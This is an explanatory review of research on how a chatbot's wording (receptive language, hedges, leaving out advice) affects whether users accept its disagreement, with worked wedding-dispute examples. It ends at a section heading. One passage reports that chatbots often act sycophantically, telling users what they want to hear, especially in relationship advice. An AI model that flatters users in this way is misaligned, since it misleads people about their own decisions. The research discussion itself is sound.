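# How conversational style affects users' receptiveness to AI systems that disagree with them

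## What it means for a chatbot to disagree and for a user to accept it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People use chatbots to look up facts, argue about politics and decide what to do in their own lives. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users. In about 38,000 of the roughly 639,000 conversations that remained, people asked what they should do in their personal lives, on matters such as relationships, careers, money and health.

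A useful chatbot has to be able to give unwelcome answers, such as telling a user that they have a fact wrong or that their plan is unwise. It can word the same message in many ways. Conversational style is the manner of a reply, as opposed to its conclusion, and it may affect whether users listen, how they feel about the exchange, and whether they come back. Social psychologists first studied style in disagreements between people. In recent years, they and computer scientists have run similar experiments with chatbots.

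### What counts as disagreement

A chatbot disagrees with a user when its reply conflicts with something the user believes, values or intends, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs of its own. Researchers have studied several different kinds of disagreement.

The simplest form of disagreement is a factual correction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 US survey participants talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic policy misconception that each of them held. Another form is political argument. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) asked 1,035 American adults for their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Most of them then chatted with a bot that argued against the view they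 held most strongly.

A chatbot can also tell users that they behaved badly. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posters only ask a question, but Isley and colleagues assume that people would rather hear that they were in the right, so they count a verdict against the poster as disagreement. Finally, a chatbot can advise against a plan. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations and tell a chatbot what they planned to do. One version of the chatbot gave answers like "You should not buy a new larger television."

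Whether a user should accept a chatbot's disagreement depends on the subject. A user who gives up a false belief about the economy is better informed. Moral verdicts are less certain. Participants in Isley and colleagues' experiment disagreed 27% of the time with the verdict that a Reddit poster was in the wrong, even when the top-ranked comment and a language model had both reached it. In politics, Hruschka and Appel chose topics where they considered more moderate views a fair democratic aim, and they warn against using the same method to soften people's opposition to racist or sexist positions. Users' plans for their own dinner or television are ultimately theirs to decide.

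A small invented case combines a moral verdict with advice against a plan. A user writes that it is fair to skip their sister's wedding, because she borrowed their car without asking. The chatbot's assessment is that it is not fair. Put bluntly, the reply might run:

> No, that is not fair. Borrowing a car without asking is a minor wrong, and it does not justify missing your sister's wedding, which you can't make up for later.

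The reply gives a verdict, a reason and a piece of advice, all without softening. It states each claim as certain, doesn't acknowledge the user's annoyance about the car, uses "not" or "can't" in every sentence and ends with a command. A writer could change any of these features without changing the verdict, the reason or the advice.

Family quarrels are also a subject on which chatbots quite often fail to disagree. In Anthropic's work on personal guidance, quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier detected sycophancy (roughly, telling people what they want to hear) in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships.

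### Receptive wording and user openness

Researchers use "receptiveness" for both a way of speaking and a listener's state of mind. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) defines the way of speaking as the use of language to communicate a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. Typical signs are hedges such as "perhaps", acknowledgements of the other person's view, and few flat negations. The Journalist's Resource's *Being receptive to opposing views* covers a research review by Julia Minson and Frances Chen, who define the listener's receptiveness as a willingness to hear, consider and weigh opposing opinions in a fairly impartial way. Psychologists measure this trait with a questionnaire. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024), a paper on rewording online disagreements, calls it "dispositional" receptiveness to distinguish it from the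 way of speaking.

It is clearer to call what the chatbot does "receptive wording" and the user's readiness to consider a view they do not hold "user openness". The experiments test whether receptive wording produces user openness, which is hard to state if one word covers both.

The definition of receptive wording has changed in a way that makes it easier to apply to chatbots. Yeomans and colleagues defined it as communicating one's willingness to engage, while *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* defines it as language that demonstrates engagement in behaviour. A reader can check a reply for such language without deciding whether a language model is willing to do anything.

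A chatbot can word its reply receptively and still tell the user they are wrong. Receptive wording therefore differs from deference, in which the model shifts its judgement towards what the user wants to hear. Likewise, an open user may listen carefully and keep their original view. Minson and Chen describe two highly receptive people who think hard about each other's ideas and conclude that a reasonable person could hold either, without changing their minds.

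### Four outcomes

To say that a user "accepted" a disagreement can therefore mean several things, and Hruschka and Appel measured four of them separately.

The most obvious form of acceptance is a changed view. Hruschka and Appel placed participants on an 11-point scale between an extreme liberal and an extreme conservative position, before and after the chat, and measured issue polarization as the distance from the middle. This measure would miss a complete change of view, since a person who moved from one end of the scale to the other would get the same score as before.

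Warmer feelings towards the disagreeing party, whether the chatbot itself or the people who share the view it defended, are a separate matter. Hruschka and Appel measured feelings towards people by asking participants to rate someone who would disagree with them on the issue, on a slider from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). The average rating before the chat was below 40 in both of their experiments. This kind of coldness towards the other side is called affective polarization.

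Intellectual humility is recognizing that one's beliefs and knowledge may be limited or mistaken. Participants rated their agreement with statements about, for example, being open to new information that might change their view. This outcome is the closest of the four to user openness. The last outcome is willingness to continue. Hruschka and Appel measured it by asking participants how willing they were to interact with the same chatbot again and to interact with a person who did not share their opinion.

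A user can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose that two users both want to skip the wedding. One gets the blunt reply and the other a gentler reply with the same verdict. Their answers to a short questionnaire might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Outcome | Question | User who got the blunt reply | User who got the gentler reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed view | How fair is it to skip the wedding? (0 to 10) | 9 before, 3 after | 9 before, 9 after |
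| Warmer feelings | How warmly do you feel towards the chatbot? (0 to 100) | 15 | 80 |
| Intellectual humility | Could you be missing something here? (1 to 7) | 2 | 6 |
| Willingness to continue | Would you talk to this chatbot again? (1 to 7) | 1 | 7 |

Suppose a chatbot disagrees with two users who each plan to skip a wedding. The first decides to go, is as certain of the new view as of the old one, and never returns to the chat. The second enjoys the conversation and admits to some doubt, but still plans to stay home. Which of them counts as having accepted the disagreement depends on which questionnaire item the researcher reports.

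Researchers need experiments to find out what real users do, and a few terms recur in them. Random assignment means that chance decides which version of a chatbot each participant uses, so the groups do not differ systematically in anything else. A control group does not receive the treatment under study and shows what would have happened without it; Hruschka and Appel's control group had a pleasant chat with a bot about firefighters. Preregistration means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Researchers usually call about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method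 that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

In Hruschka and Appel's two preregistered experiments, a chatbot's style made little difference to participants' views but more to their feelings and their willingness to talk to it again, a pattern similar to the table's but less stark. One chatbot argued bluntly. Another argued against the same views with receptive wording and also asked questions. Both left participants with less extreme views than the control group, by almost the same amount: d was 0.28 for the blunt chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.44) and 0.27 for the receptive one (0.11 to 0.43). After the receptive chat, participants warmed more towards people who disagreed with them, as measured on the 0-to-100 slider, than they did after the blunt chat (d = 0.55, 0.39 to 0.71). The gap in willingness to talk to the same chatbot again was larger,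 at 1.35 (1.17 to 1.53). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant who met the receptive chatbot was more willing to return than about nine in ten of those who met the blunt one.

Other work also suggests that views and feelings can change separately. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive messages from a language model moderated some people's political attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on democratic reciprocity, which is roughly tolerance of political opponents.

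Willingness to continue can be a misleading sign of success, because a chatbot can raise it by not disagreeing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants were generally most satisfied, and more willing to have similar discussions in future, when the chatbot was on their own political side and agreed with them. By the second round of that experiment's survey, all but one of the effects on political attitudes that the paper discusses were no longer statistically significant. Hruschka and Appel took their measurements straight after the chat, so their figures describe only its immediate effects.

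### Why people resist

People can reject a good argument for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, reviewed research from psychology, marketing and communication and sorted the motives for resisting into threats to freedom, reluctance to change and worries about deception. They present the scheme as preliminary because they knew of no research testing how these motives relate to the ways people resist.

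Reactance is psychologists' term for the anger and resistance that arise when people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. Schumpe and Leander (2025) explain in *Rebels for a reason* that Brehm thought of reactance as a drive to win the freedom back, which is why a forbidden option can become more attractive. Researchers rarely observe this drive directly. They infer it from people's anger and counterarguments, and some have questioned whether those signs show a motive at all.

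Forceful wording often triggers reactance, especially phrases such as "you must" that leave no room for refusal. Fransen and colleagues note that even advice in a person's own interest can trigger it, and that people sometimes end up further from the recommended course than they began. A user who was still wavering about the wedding might read "Don't skip it" and decide to stay away because of that wording. In Cox and colleagues' chatbot study, the direct version provoked more reactance than a polite one and left people less inclined to follow the advice. However, the participants were only imagining the plans, and people may defend real ones harder.

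Being corrected can also be embarrassing. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* draws on politeness theory, which holds that a correction threatens a person's wish for approval and autonomy, and so prompts them to discredit whoever made it. The paper's reasoning was that people might resist a chatbot's corrections less than a human's because they worry less about a computer's opinion of them. But according to its full title, chatbots succeeded "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that being seen as AI did not help.

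Much resistance never appears in the conversation. In silent counterarguing, people compare a claim with what they already believe, notice the mismatch and think of reasons to reject the claim. The wedding user may type "ok" while thinking that this was the fourth time she took the car, and that a chatbot knows nothing about the other three. Counterarguing often accompanies the anger of reactance, but a calm reader can do it too. People counterargue more when they are warned that a message is meant to persuade them, particularly if the warning gives them time to prepare.

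Suspicion of the speaker's motive works differently, since it lets people dismiss an argument without answering it. To test this, DiGiuseppe and Robison showed some participants a short message before the conversation about economic policy, which said that the model was biased against their party. The chatbot's correction still changed these participants' beliefs, but 28% less than it did after a neutral message. They also trusted AI less and were less willing to use it.

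## Conversational receptiveness and how it is measured

To test whether wording can lower this kind of resistance, researchers first need to measure how receptive a text is. Because writers are poor judges of how they come across, Yeomans and colleagues asked people who disagreed with the writer to rate the text, then worked out which words and phrases went with high ratings.

### Politeness, agreement and attitude

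People easily confuse receptiveness with politeness. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive tend to become polite and formal, which does little to show that they have engaged with the other view. "Thank you for your message. Unfortunately, missing the wedding would be inappropriate" is polite, but it doesn't address what the other person said about the car. The slides also include a message about policing that ranks in the 2nd percentile for receptiveness. Its writer argues that hostility towards the police leaves people in some neighbourhoods to fend for themselves. The writer doesn't insult the reader, but never mentions what the other person thinks.

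A chatbot can also agree without being receptive. Isley and colleagues imagine a user who likes a poem and asks whether the chatbot likes it. The answer "I like the poem" would side with the user without engaging with anything they said. Pointing out partial agreement, such as a shared concern, does count as receptive, even when the chatbot disagrees on the main question.

In *Why Won't You Listen to Me?*, Minson, Chen and Tinsley developed an 18-item self-report questionnaire to measure people's attitude rather than their wording. But people in an argument can't see each other's scores, and someone who is ready to reconsider may not come across that way in writing.

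### From readers' ratings to a formula

The original software was trained on 543 messages. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes an updated version trained on 2,860. Online workers wrote these messages, which averaged about 70 words, in reply to someone who disagreed with them about either confrontations between police and minority suspects or how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. Some workers wrote naturally, while others tried to sound receptive. Then 5,454 raters who disagreed with the writers each scored two messages, using a version of the 18-item questionnaire adapted to describe the writer.

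The software counts features such as hedges and negations in each message. A regression then finds the feature weights, or coefficients, that best predict the average rating. The researchers used LASSO, a type of regression that shrinks the weights and drops features that add little to the prediction. They also removed "I" and "you" by hand, because those words mattered almost entirely as parts of phrases like "I understand" and "you're right".

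A positive coefficient raises the predicted rating and a negative one lowers it. The last column shows each feature's importance, which the researchers define as its coefficient multiplied by how often writers use it.

| Feature | Examples | Uses per 100 words | Coefficient | Uses × coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | I agree, you are right | 1.02 | 0.263 | 0.268 |
| Acknowledgement | I understand, I get | 0.47 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
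| Subjectivity | I think, in my opinion | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| Hedges | sometimes, maybe | 1.97 | 0.037 | 0.073 |
| Positive emotion | great, not bad | 3.23 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Reasoning | because, therefore | 0.33 | -0.004 | -0.001 |
| Negative emotion | terrible, not good | 4.45 | -0.006 | -0.027 |
| Disagreement | I don't agree | 0.16 | -0.023 | -0.004 |
| Limiting adverbs | just, only, simply | 0.39 | -0.053 | -0.021 |
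| Negations | did not, never | 1.80 | -0.071 | -0.128 |

The accepted manuscript swaps the examples for agreement and acknowledgement, and also those for subjectivity and hedges. The examples above follow the definitions in its text. If the manuscript swapped the feature names instead, each coefficient would belong to the other feature in its pair, but little would change because the two coefficients are close.

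Agreement and acknowledgement have by far the largest coefficients, each about seven times that of hedges. Negations have a much smaller coefficient, but writers use them almost four times as often as acknowledgements, so the two are about the same size in the last column. A writer who wants to seem more receptive gains most per phrase from adding "I understand" or "I agree", but has more opportunities to cut a "not". This assumes that the phrases themselves affected the ratings. People who write "I understand" may also argue more fairly, and the regression can't fully separate the two effects.

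### HEAR and the wedding reply

Few people could keep ten weights in mind during an argument, so the acronym HEAR reduces them to four pieces of advice: hedge your claims, emphasize agreement, acknowledge the other perspective and reframe to the positive. Emphasizing agreement means naming common ground ("We both care about..."). Reframing means describing a good outcome instead of only what is wrong ("Let's look for an approach that..."). The four are ordered to spell a word rather than by importance, so hedging comes first even though its coefficient is small.

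The blunt reply to the user who planned to skip their sister's wedding could become:

> I understand why you're annoyed, and I agree that your sister should have asked before taking the car. I think it would be unfair to skip the wedding, though. Taking the car was probably a minor wrong, and a wedding happens once.

The verdict and the reason are the same. Besides its opening "No", the blunt version has three negations in 30 words, more than five times the usual rate. It has no agreement, acknowledgement, hedge or "I think", while the rewrite has one of each and no negations. The rewrite has more negative words ("annoyed", "unfair", "wrong"), but their coefficient is so small that it would take about forty to cancel one acknowledgement.

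The blunt reply had already granted that the sister did something wrong, since it called the borrowing "a minor wrong". The rewrite makes the same concession but presents it as a point in the user's favour.

These comparisons show that the rewrite should score higher, but not by how much, because the paper gives no unit for its coefficients. Isley and colleagues built a newer measure that has one. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores a text from 0 to 4 on each of ten features. Isley and colleagues then fitted weights to the same 2,860 rated messages. Suppose the model gave the blunt reply 3 for negation and 0 for everything else. The formula starts at -0.470 and subtracts 0.103 for each point of negation, so the reply would score -0.78. If the rewrite got 2 each for hedging (weight 0.107), emphasized agreement (0.117) and acknowledgement (0.130), and 0 for everything else, it would score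 0.24.

In this formula, hedging has nearly as much weight as acknowledgement. Its weight probably differs between the two measures because they define hedging differently. The older software counts every "sometimes", even when it softens nothing, and puts "I think" in a separate category. The judge rates how much the text as a whole softens its claims, and counts "I think" as softening. The weight of negative emotion changes even more, from almost the smallest to the largest (-0.351), presumably because the judge rates hostility, contempt and insults towards the other person, while the software counts any negative word about anything.

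The newer measure also includes two types of question that HEAR leaves out. Open questions that invite the other person to explain have the largest positive weight, 0.179, and cross-examining questions have a weight of -0.122.

### How accurate the scores are

People don't agree very well on which messages are receptive. Given two messages by writers on the same side of the same issue, a rater put them in the same order as the other raters 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The updated software's accuracy was 60.7%, about the same as a human rater's. A politeness model was only 54.8% accurate and a model of positive and negative sentiment 54.2%, so the raters were responding to more than politeness or positive tone. Training the software on one of the two topics and testing it on the other lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 60.1%.

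Scores from Isley and colleagues' judge correlated with human ratings at 0.48 on messages left out of the fitting, compared with 0.34 for the older software. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The judge's scores account for 23% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), and the software's scores account for 12%. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, then for two messages picked at random, the one the judge scores higher will also have the higher human rating about 66% of the time, compared with about 61% for the software. Even a perfect measure would have a correlation well below 1 because the human ratings are so noisy.

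This measure is too rough to determine whether one reply is more receptive than another. It is much more useful for comparing two chatbots' average scores, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of replies and a real difference will show.

Errors that always favour the same chatbot don't cancel out, and there is some reason to expect such errors here. Both measures were trained on people's arguments about policing and campus assault, but Isley and colleagues applied theirs to chatbots giving personal advice. A chatbot that opens every reply with "I understand" may get credit for acknowledgement whatever it says next. Both measures also use only words, while *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* suggests that people may show receptiveness through how they sound.

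Isley and colleagues set a score of zero at the average top comment in their Reddit data. One comment that scored 0.00 reads "You belittle him and you look down on him." A comment that scored -3.00 ends with "Grow up and be a damn parent." A reply from the language model Llama 4 Scout scored 3.09 for saying that a poster's reaction "could be seen as a bit harsh". A chatbot can therefore score well above zero without being especially receptive by the standards of ordinary conversation.

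### Executives, Wikipedia editors and a recipe

Yeomans and colleagues used their original algorithm to study whether receptive wording is associated with better disagreements. They first studied senior managers, mostly from US state and local government, in a training programme. They paired managers who disagreed about the death penalty, public sector unions or police brutality, and 119 pairs exchanged five rounds of messages in an online chat. Afterwards the managers rated themselves and their partners.

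Partners also rated executives as better teammates, advisers and workplace representatives when the algorithm scored those executives as more receptive. The same was true when the partners themselves rated the executives as more receptive, but this is weaker evidence because someone who likes a partner may rate them highly on everything. Executives who rated themselves as more receptive did not get higher ratings from their partners in these roles.

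The researchers then studied Wikipedia, where editors argue about changes to an article on its "talk page". They compared threads that contained personal attacks with other threads about the same articles. Editors who wrote more receptive posts at the start were less likely to be attacked by those who disagreed with them. The researchers didn't assign the editors a style, though, and a thread may start more receptively because there is less to fight about.

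A final experiment did assign a style, teaching some writers a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm while a control group wrote as they normally would. Readers who disagreed with the writers found those who followed the recipe more desirable as future partners and their messages more persuasive. According to Braver Angels' *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, the researchers' account for general readers, the recipe also shifted readers' beliefs more. That is a stronger claim, since a reader can call a message persuasive without changing their mind.

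People seem to need reminders of the recipe. In a later experiment with 1,104 participants, Yeomans and colleagues compared the recipe with automatic coaching that gave writers immediate feedback on the features they had used. Both made writers more receptive than before, but the recipe's effect shrank over time while the coaching's effect grew.

Francesca Gino, who wrote the 2020 paper with four co-authors, faces accusations of falsifying data in other work. According to Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's collaborators where their data came from, she did not collect the data for any of the paper's five studies. All four co-authors responded, but the project did not vet their answers. Gino did not co-write the later paper with the updated algorithm, but it reuses some of the 2020 data.

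### Whether receptive wording spreads

People may respond to a receptive speaker in kind, or they may take the speaker's hedges and concessions as weakness and argue harder. In several studies with 17,184 participants in total, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* tested which of these happens.

In the forums of two online courses, students who disagreed politically wrote more receptive comments under more receptive posts. Adjusting for the topic and for who chose to comment reduced this relationship by nearly half. After the adjustment, posts that were one standard deviation more receptive had comments that were 0.06 standard deviations more receptive, a small but still detectable difference.

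The executives' chats avoid the problem of people choosing whom to answer. Partners' receptiveness scores were unrelated in the first round, before they had read each other's messages, but in later rounds each person's score tracked the receptiveness of the partner's last message. Nearly all of the change came from the partner who started out less receptive.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigned 729 liberals and conservatives to a brief lesson in receptive wording or to an unrelated text. Each then replied to a political opponent's message, and 2,328 people from the opponent's side answered these replies. Training made the writers' own wording much more receptive (d = 1.44). Their readers, who knew nothing about the training, also wrote more receptively (d = 0.31), though measured in the same units, this effect was only about a seventh as large as the effect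 on the writers.

Copying particular phrases accounted for 45% of the effect on readers. Another 38% came from readers using different features from the writer's, such as replying to a hedge with an agreement. The researchers think this shows that readers engaged with the other view and weren't just mimicking it. That seems plausible, but the software only measures wording, and a habit of replying politely to polite messages could produce the same pattern.

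Readers also rated trained writers higher than untrained ones, with averages of 3.07 and 2.52 on a 1-to-5 scale that combined trustworthiness, reasonableness, likeability and willingness to interact again. Ratings of other people on the writer's side rose much less, from 2.17 to 2.25. A replication in which 1,787 people read the messages without replying found almost the same gain for the writer, so the improvement does not depend on readers having written something receptive themselves. The gain for the writer's side was uncertain in the replication alone but remained when the researchers combined the two samples.

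The researchers also looked at which features accounted for the better opinion of the writers. Agreement explained about 27% of it, acknowledgement 12.5% and hedges 1%, in line with the coefficients. They call this analysis exploratory, and it can't show what would happen if a writer changed only one feature.

In the last experiment, 2,337 people from the trained writers' side read these exchanges and judged the person who had answered. They preferred people who had answered a trained writer, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, so the training's indirect benefit was very small. Everyone involved was human, so the studies don't show whether users echo a chatbot's receptive wording. They also didn't test whether anyone's political views became less extreme.

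### Conversations about vaccines

In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo compared receptive wording with deliberate persuasion in five preregistered experiments on COVID-19 vaccines. In the first, people who supported vaccination wrote to someone who was hesitant, with instructions either to be as persuasive as possible or to use receptive wording. In the second, hesitant participants wrote down their reasons, and each then received a reply to what they had written. In the third, pairs talked live for 15 minutes. All the supporters had instructions to persuade, and some also received training in receptive wording.

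Supporters with the training were as persuasive as those who were simply trying to persuade. This is surprising because hedging and granting points might be expected to make someone less persuasive. However, the result doesn't show that either approach changed many minds, and the supporters in the live conversations who used receptive wording were also trying to persuade.

Hesitant participants were more interested in hearing what supporters trained in receptive wording thought about other topics. The trained supporters also came across as more reasonable and trustworthy than people writing in their natural tone. The training led supporters to think better of their hesitant partners, even though those partners had received no training.

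Minson and colleagues also asked people how willing they would be to discuss vaccines with someone who held the opposite view. Participants answered before the training, after it, and then again assuming the other person had received the same training. Willingness was 50% higher in the third answer than in the first. However, participants only imagined the conversation, and answering three times may have made it easy for them to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

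## Hedging the challenge

Hedging is the first piece of advice in HEAR, and people hedge for two different reasons. A courteous hedge softens a claim out of consideration for the listener, and the speaker may be completely sure of it. An uncertainty hedge expresses doubt. The same words can be used for either purpose. "I think" is usually a courtesy in "I think you're in my seat", but a person who says "I think the train leaves at six" may be unsure and want you to check.

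With a courteous hedge, the chatbot's reply to the user who plans to skip their sister's wedding could be:

> I think it might be a little unfair to skip your sister's wedding because she borrowed your car.

With an uncertainty hedge, it could be:

> Skipping the wedding over one borrowed car is probably unfair. I only know about this one time, though. If your sister has been taking advantage of you for years, I might see it differently.

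The uncertainty hedge shows the user that the chatbot is somewhat unsure about the sister's past behaviour. A user who is thinking that this was the fourth time she took the car now has a reason to type it. The courteous hedge shows only that the chatbot is being gentle, and a user who takes "might" and "a little" literally will wrongly conclude that it half agrees with them.

### Why a hedge might lower resistance

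The argument that hedging makes users less inclined to argue back has four premises:

1. A flat verdict leaves the user a choice between giving in and arguing, and people who feel cornered tend to argue.
2. A hedge shows that the speaker is open to another view.
3. A user who sees that openness feels less need to defend their own view, and so thinks of fewer counterarguments.
4. A user who is thinking of fewer counterarguments pays more attention to the reasons, which then have a better chance of changing their mind.

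Research on reactance supports the idea that people resist when they feel pressured, but its clearest examples are commands such as "you must". Saying "That is unfair" expresses a judgment and leaves the user free to decide what to do.

The idea that a hedge signals openness has better support. Hussein and Tormala (2021) reviewed research in which people became more persuasive by doing things that ought to weaken their case, such as expressing doubt about it. They call these "acts of receptiveness" and sort them into conveying uncertainty, acknowledging mistakes, highlighting drawbacks and asking questions. If hedges work this way, though, a hedge added only out of courtesy works by conveying doubt that the speaker doesn't have.

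The step from openness to fewer counterarguments is the weakest. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, the marketing professor Jonah Berger recommends hedging to managers because it makes people more comfortable sharing opposing views. If so, a hedge would make users argue more, at least openly. That could still be an improvement, since a chatbot can answer only the objections that users type.

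Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which readers viewed a restaurant more favorably when a food critic's review sounded uncertain than when it sounded certain. Readers expect experts to be sure, so the doubt surprised them and they read the review more carefully. Closer reading helps only if the reasons are good. The effect also depends on surprise rather than lowered resistance, and a chatbot that hedged in every reply would soon stop surprising people.

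### Whether a hedged claim sounds weak

The rival prediction is that users will hear a hedge as weakness and dismiss the claim. It goes back to the anthropologist William O'Barr, who studied over 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged more than judges and expert witnesses. Later experiments generally found that this "powerless" style made speakers less persuasive. But *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* (Oba and Berger, 2022) points out that most of these experiments also added hesitations and fillers such as "uh", and the few that tested hedges alone got conflicting results. Research on science communication is also mixed. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found that the effects varied with the type of uncertainty.

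Oba and Berger suspected that researchers had been wrong to treat all hedges alike. They offered 111 people a choice of two articles, one of which would take longer to read for the same pay. A comment, supposedly from an earlier participant, recommended the longer one. When the comment read "This will be a great article", 63% chose it. "I believe this will be a great article" did equally well, but with "I guess" only 20% chose it.

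In a second experiment, 68% followed the unhedged recommendation, 63% followed one that began "Looks to me like", and 44% followed one that began "Looks like". The gap between the two hedged versions could be due to chance. Oba and Berger think that people seem more confident when they present a claim as their own, and that readers respond to this confidence. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the advantage of personal hedges shrank when the speaker was a brand, and users could plausibly see a chatbot as either a speaker or a product.

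Neither experiment found a hedge that worked better than an unhedged statement. However, the participants had no opinion about the articles to defend, and nobody was contradicting them. The experiments could therefore show the drawbacks of hedging, but little about whether it reduces resistance to disagreement.

Early experiments with language models also found that how often people relied on an answer varied widely with its opening phrase. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These figures are rough because each probably comes from about 25 judgements, given that all are multiples of 4. Chat models of the time used "I'm not sure" more than any other expression of doubt.

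In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined whether such doubts help users. They gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one version, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". People who used this version agreed with the system less often than people who saw answers without hedges (74.8% versus 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% versus 63.9%). They were also less willing to use the system. With an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but", the changes in agreement and accuracy were smaller and could be due to chance.

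The gain in accuracy depended on how often the system was wrong. If most of its answers had been right, the same loss of trust could have left users worse off. The result seems to contradict Oba and Berger's finding that personal hedges are the more persuasive kind, but "I believe" expresses the speaker's support for a claim, while "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about it.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the wedding case. Each of 800 people read one AI verdict on whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, with reasoning that was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely"). Hedging had no clear effect on agreement. On a 7-point scale, average agreement was 3.70 for hedged reasoning, 3.85 for neutral and 3.78 for confident, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

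The wording did affect how critically people read. Park and colleagues had planted an error in most of the reasoning. Half of those who read hedged reasoning said that it contained an error, compared with 47% for neutral and 41% for confident reasoning, so hedges don't seem to have made people less inclined to look for faults. But the researchers had asked everyone whether there was an error, and people may look for faults differently when the verdict is about their own conduct.

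### Hedges on correct claims

Claims that are hedged out of courtesy are often correct. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, give some idea of the harm such hedging can do. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI system picks one from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see the system's choice and has to rely on its message.

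The researchers showed recordings of such moves to 210 people, who took the position of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely each move was to be correct and said whether they would accept it or step in. Only about 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
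| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Well-placed hedges were about as useful as seeing the board, but to place them, Poelitz and colleagues had to know which moves were wrong. A working chatbot doesn't have that information. The more realistic version added a hedge whenever the model, asked separately, spread its probabilities over many pieces. It hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones.

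Participants accepted those correct moves 87% of the time when they saw only the description, but 49% when they also saw the mistaken hedge. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves fell less, from 57% to 41%, and that drop could be due to chance. Participants also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

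The fall from 87% to 49% comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers report it descriptively, without a separate statistical test. The participants also weren't in a live conversation or defending their own views. Even so, the result suggests that hedging out of courtesy is risky, because readers who can't tell courtesy from doubt may discount a correct claim, as these participants did.

### Leaving some advice out

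A system can also withhold advice when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 people making eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, participants picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and on two of the middle decisions the AI displayed "No advice available."

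On the last two decisions, the AI recommended something other than the participant's choice in both groups, so accepting its advice meant deferring to an AI that disagreed. The researchers classed the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest as experts. These participants accepted 53.3% of the final recommendations if the AI had sometimes abstained, but only 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted slightly fewer if the AI had sometimes abstained, 68.1% compared with 73.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had the AI abstain at random and give only sound advice, so better advice can't explain the experts' result.

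One possible explanation is reactance. The AI that always advised also disagreed more often, and people who consider themselves experts might resent that. But among the experts who always got advice, those who had faced more disagreement were no less likely to accept the final recommendations. If anything, acceptance fell more over the session among those who had faced less disagreement. This comparison involves only about half of the 115 experts, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

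Wolczynski and colleagues favour a different explanation, that repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement takes effort. Experts reported less of this effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a 5-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance.

When a chatbot disagrees with a confident user, leaving out minor objections may therefore work better than hedging every objection. This is less certain for personal matters, since most people are more attached to a grievance against a sibling than to a credit card.

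### A user who is sure that antibiotics cure colds

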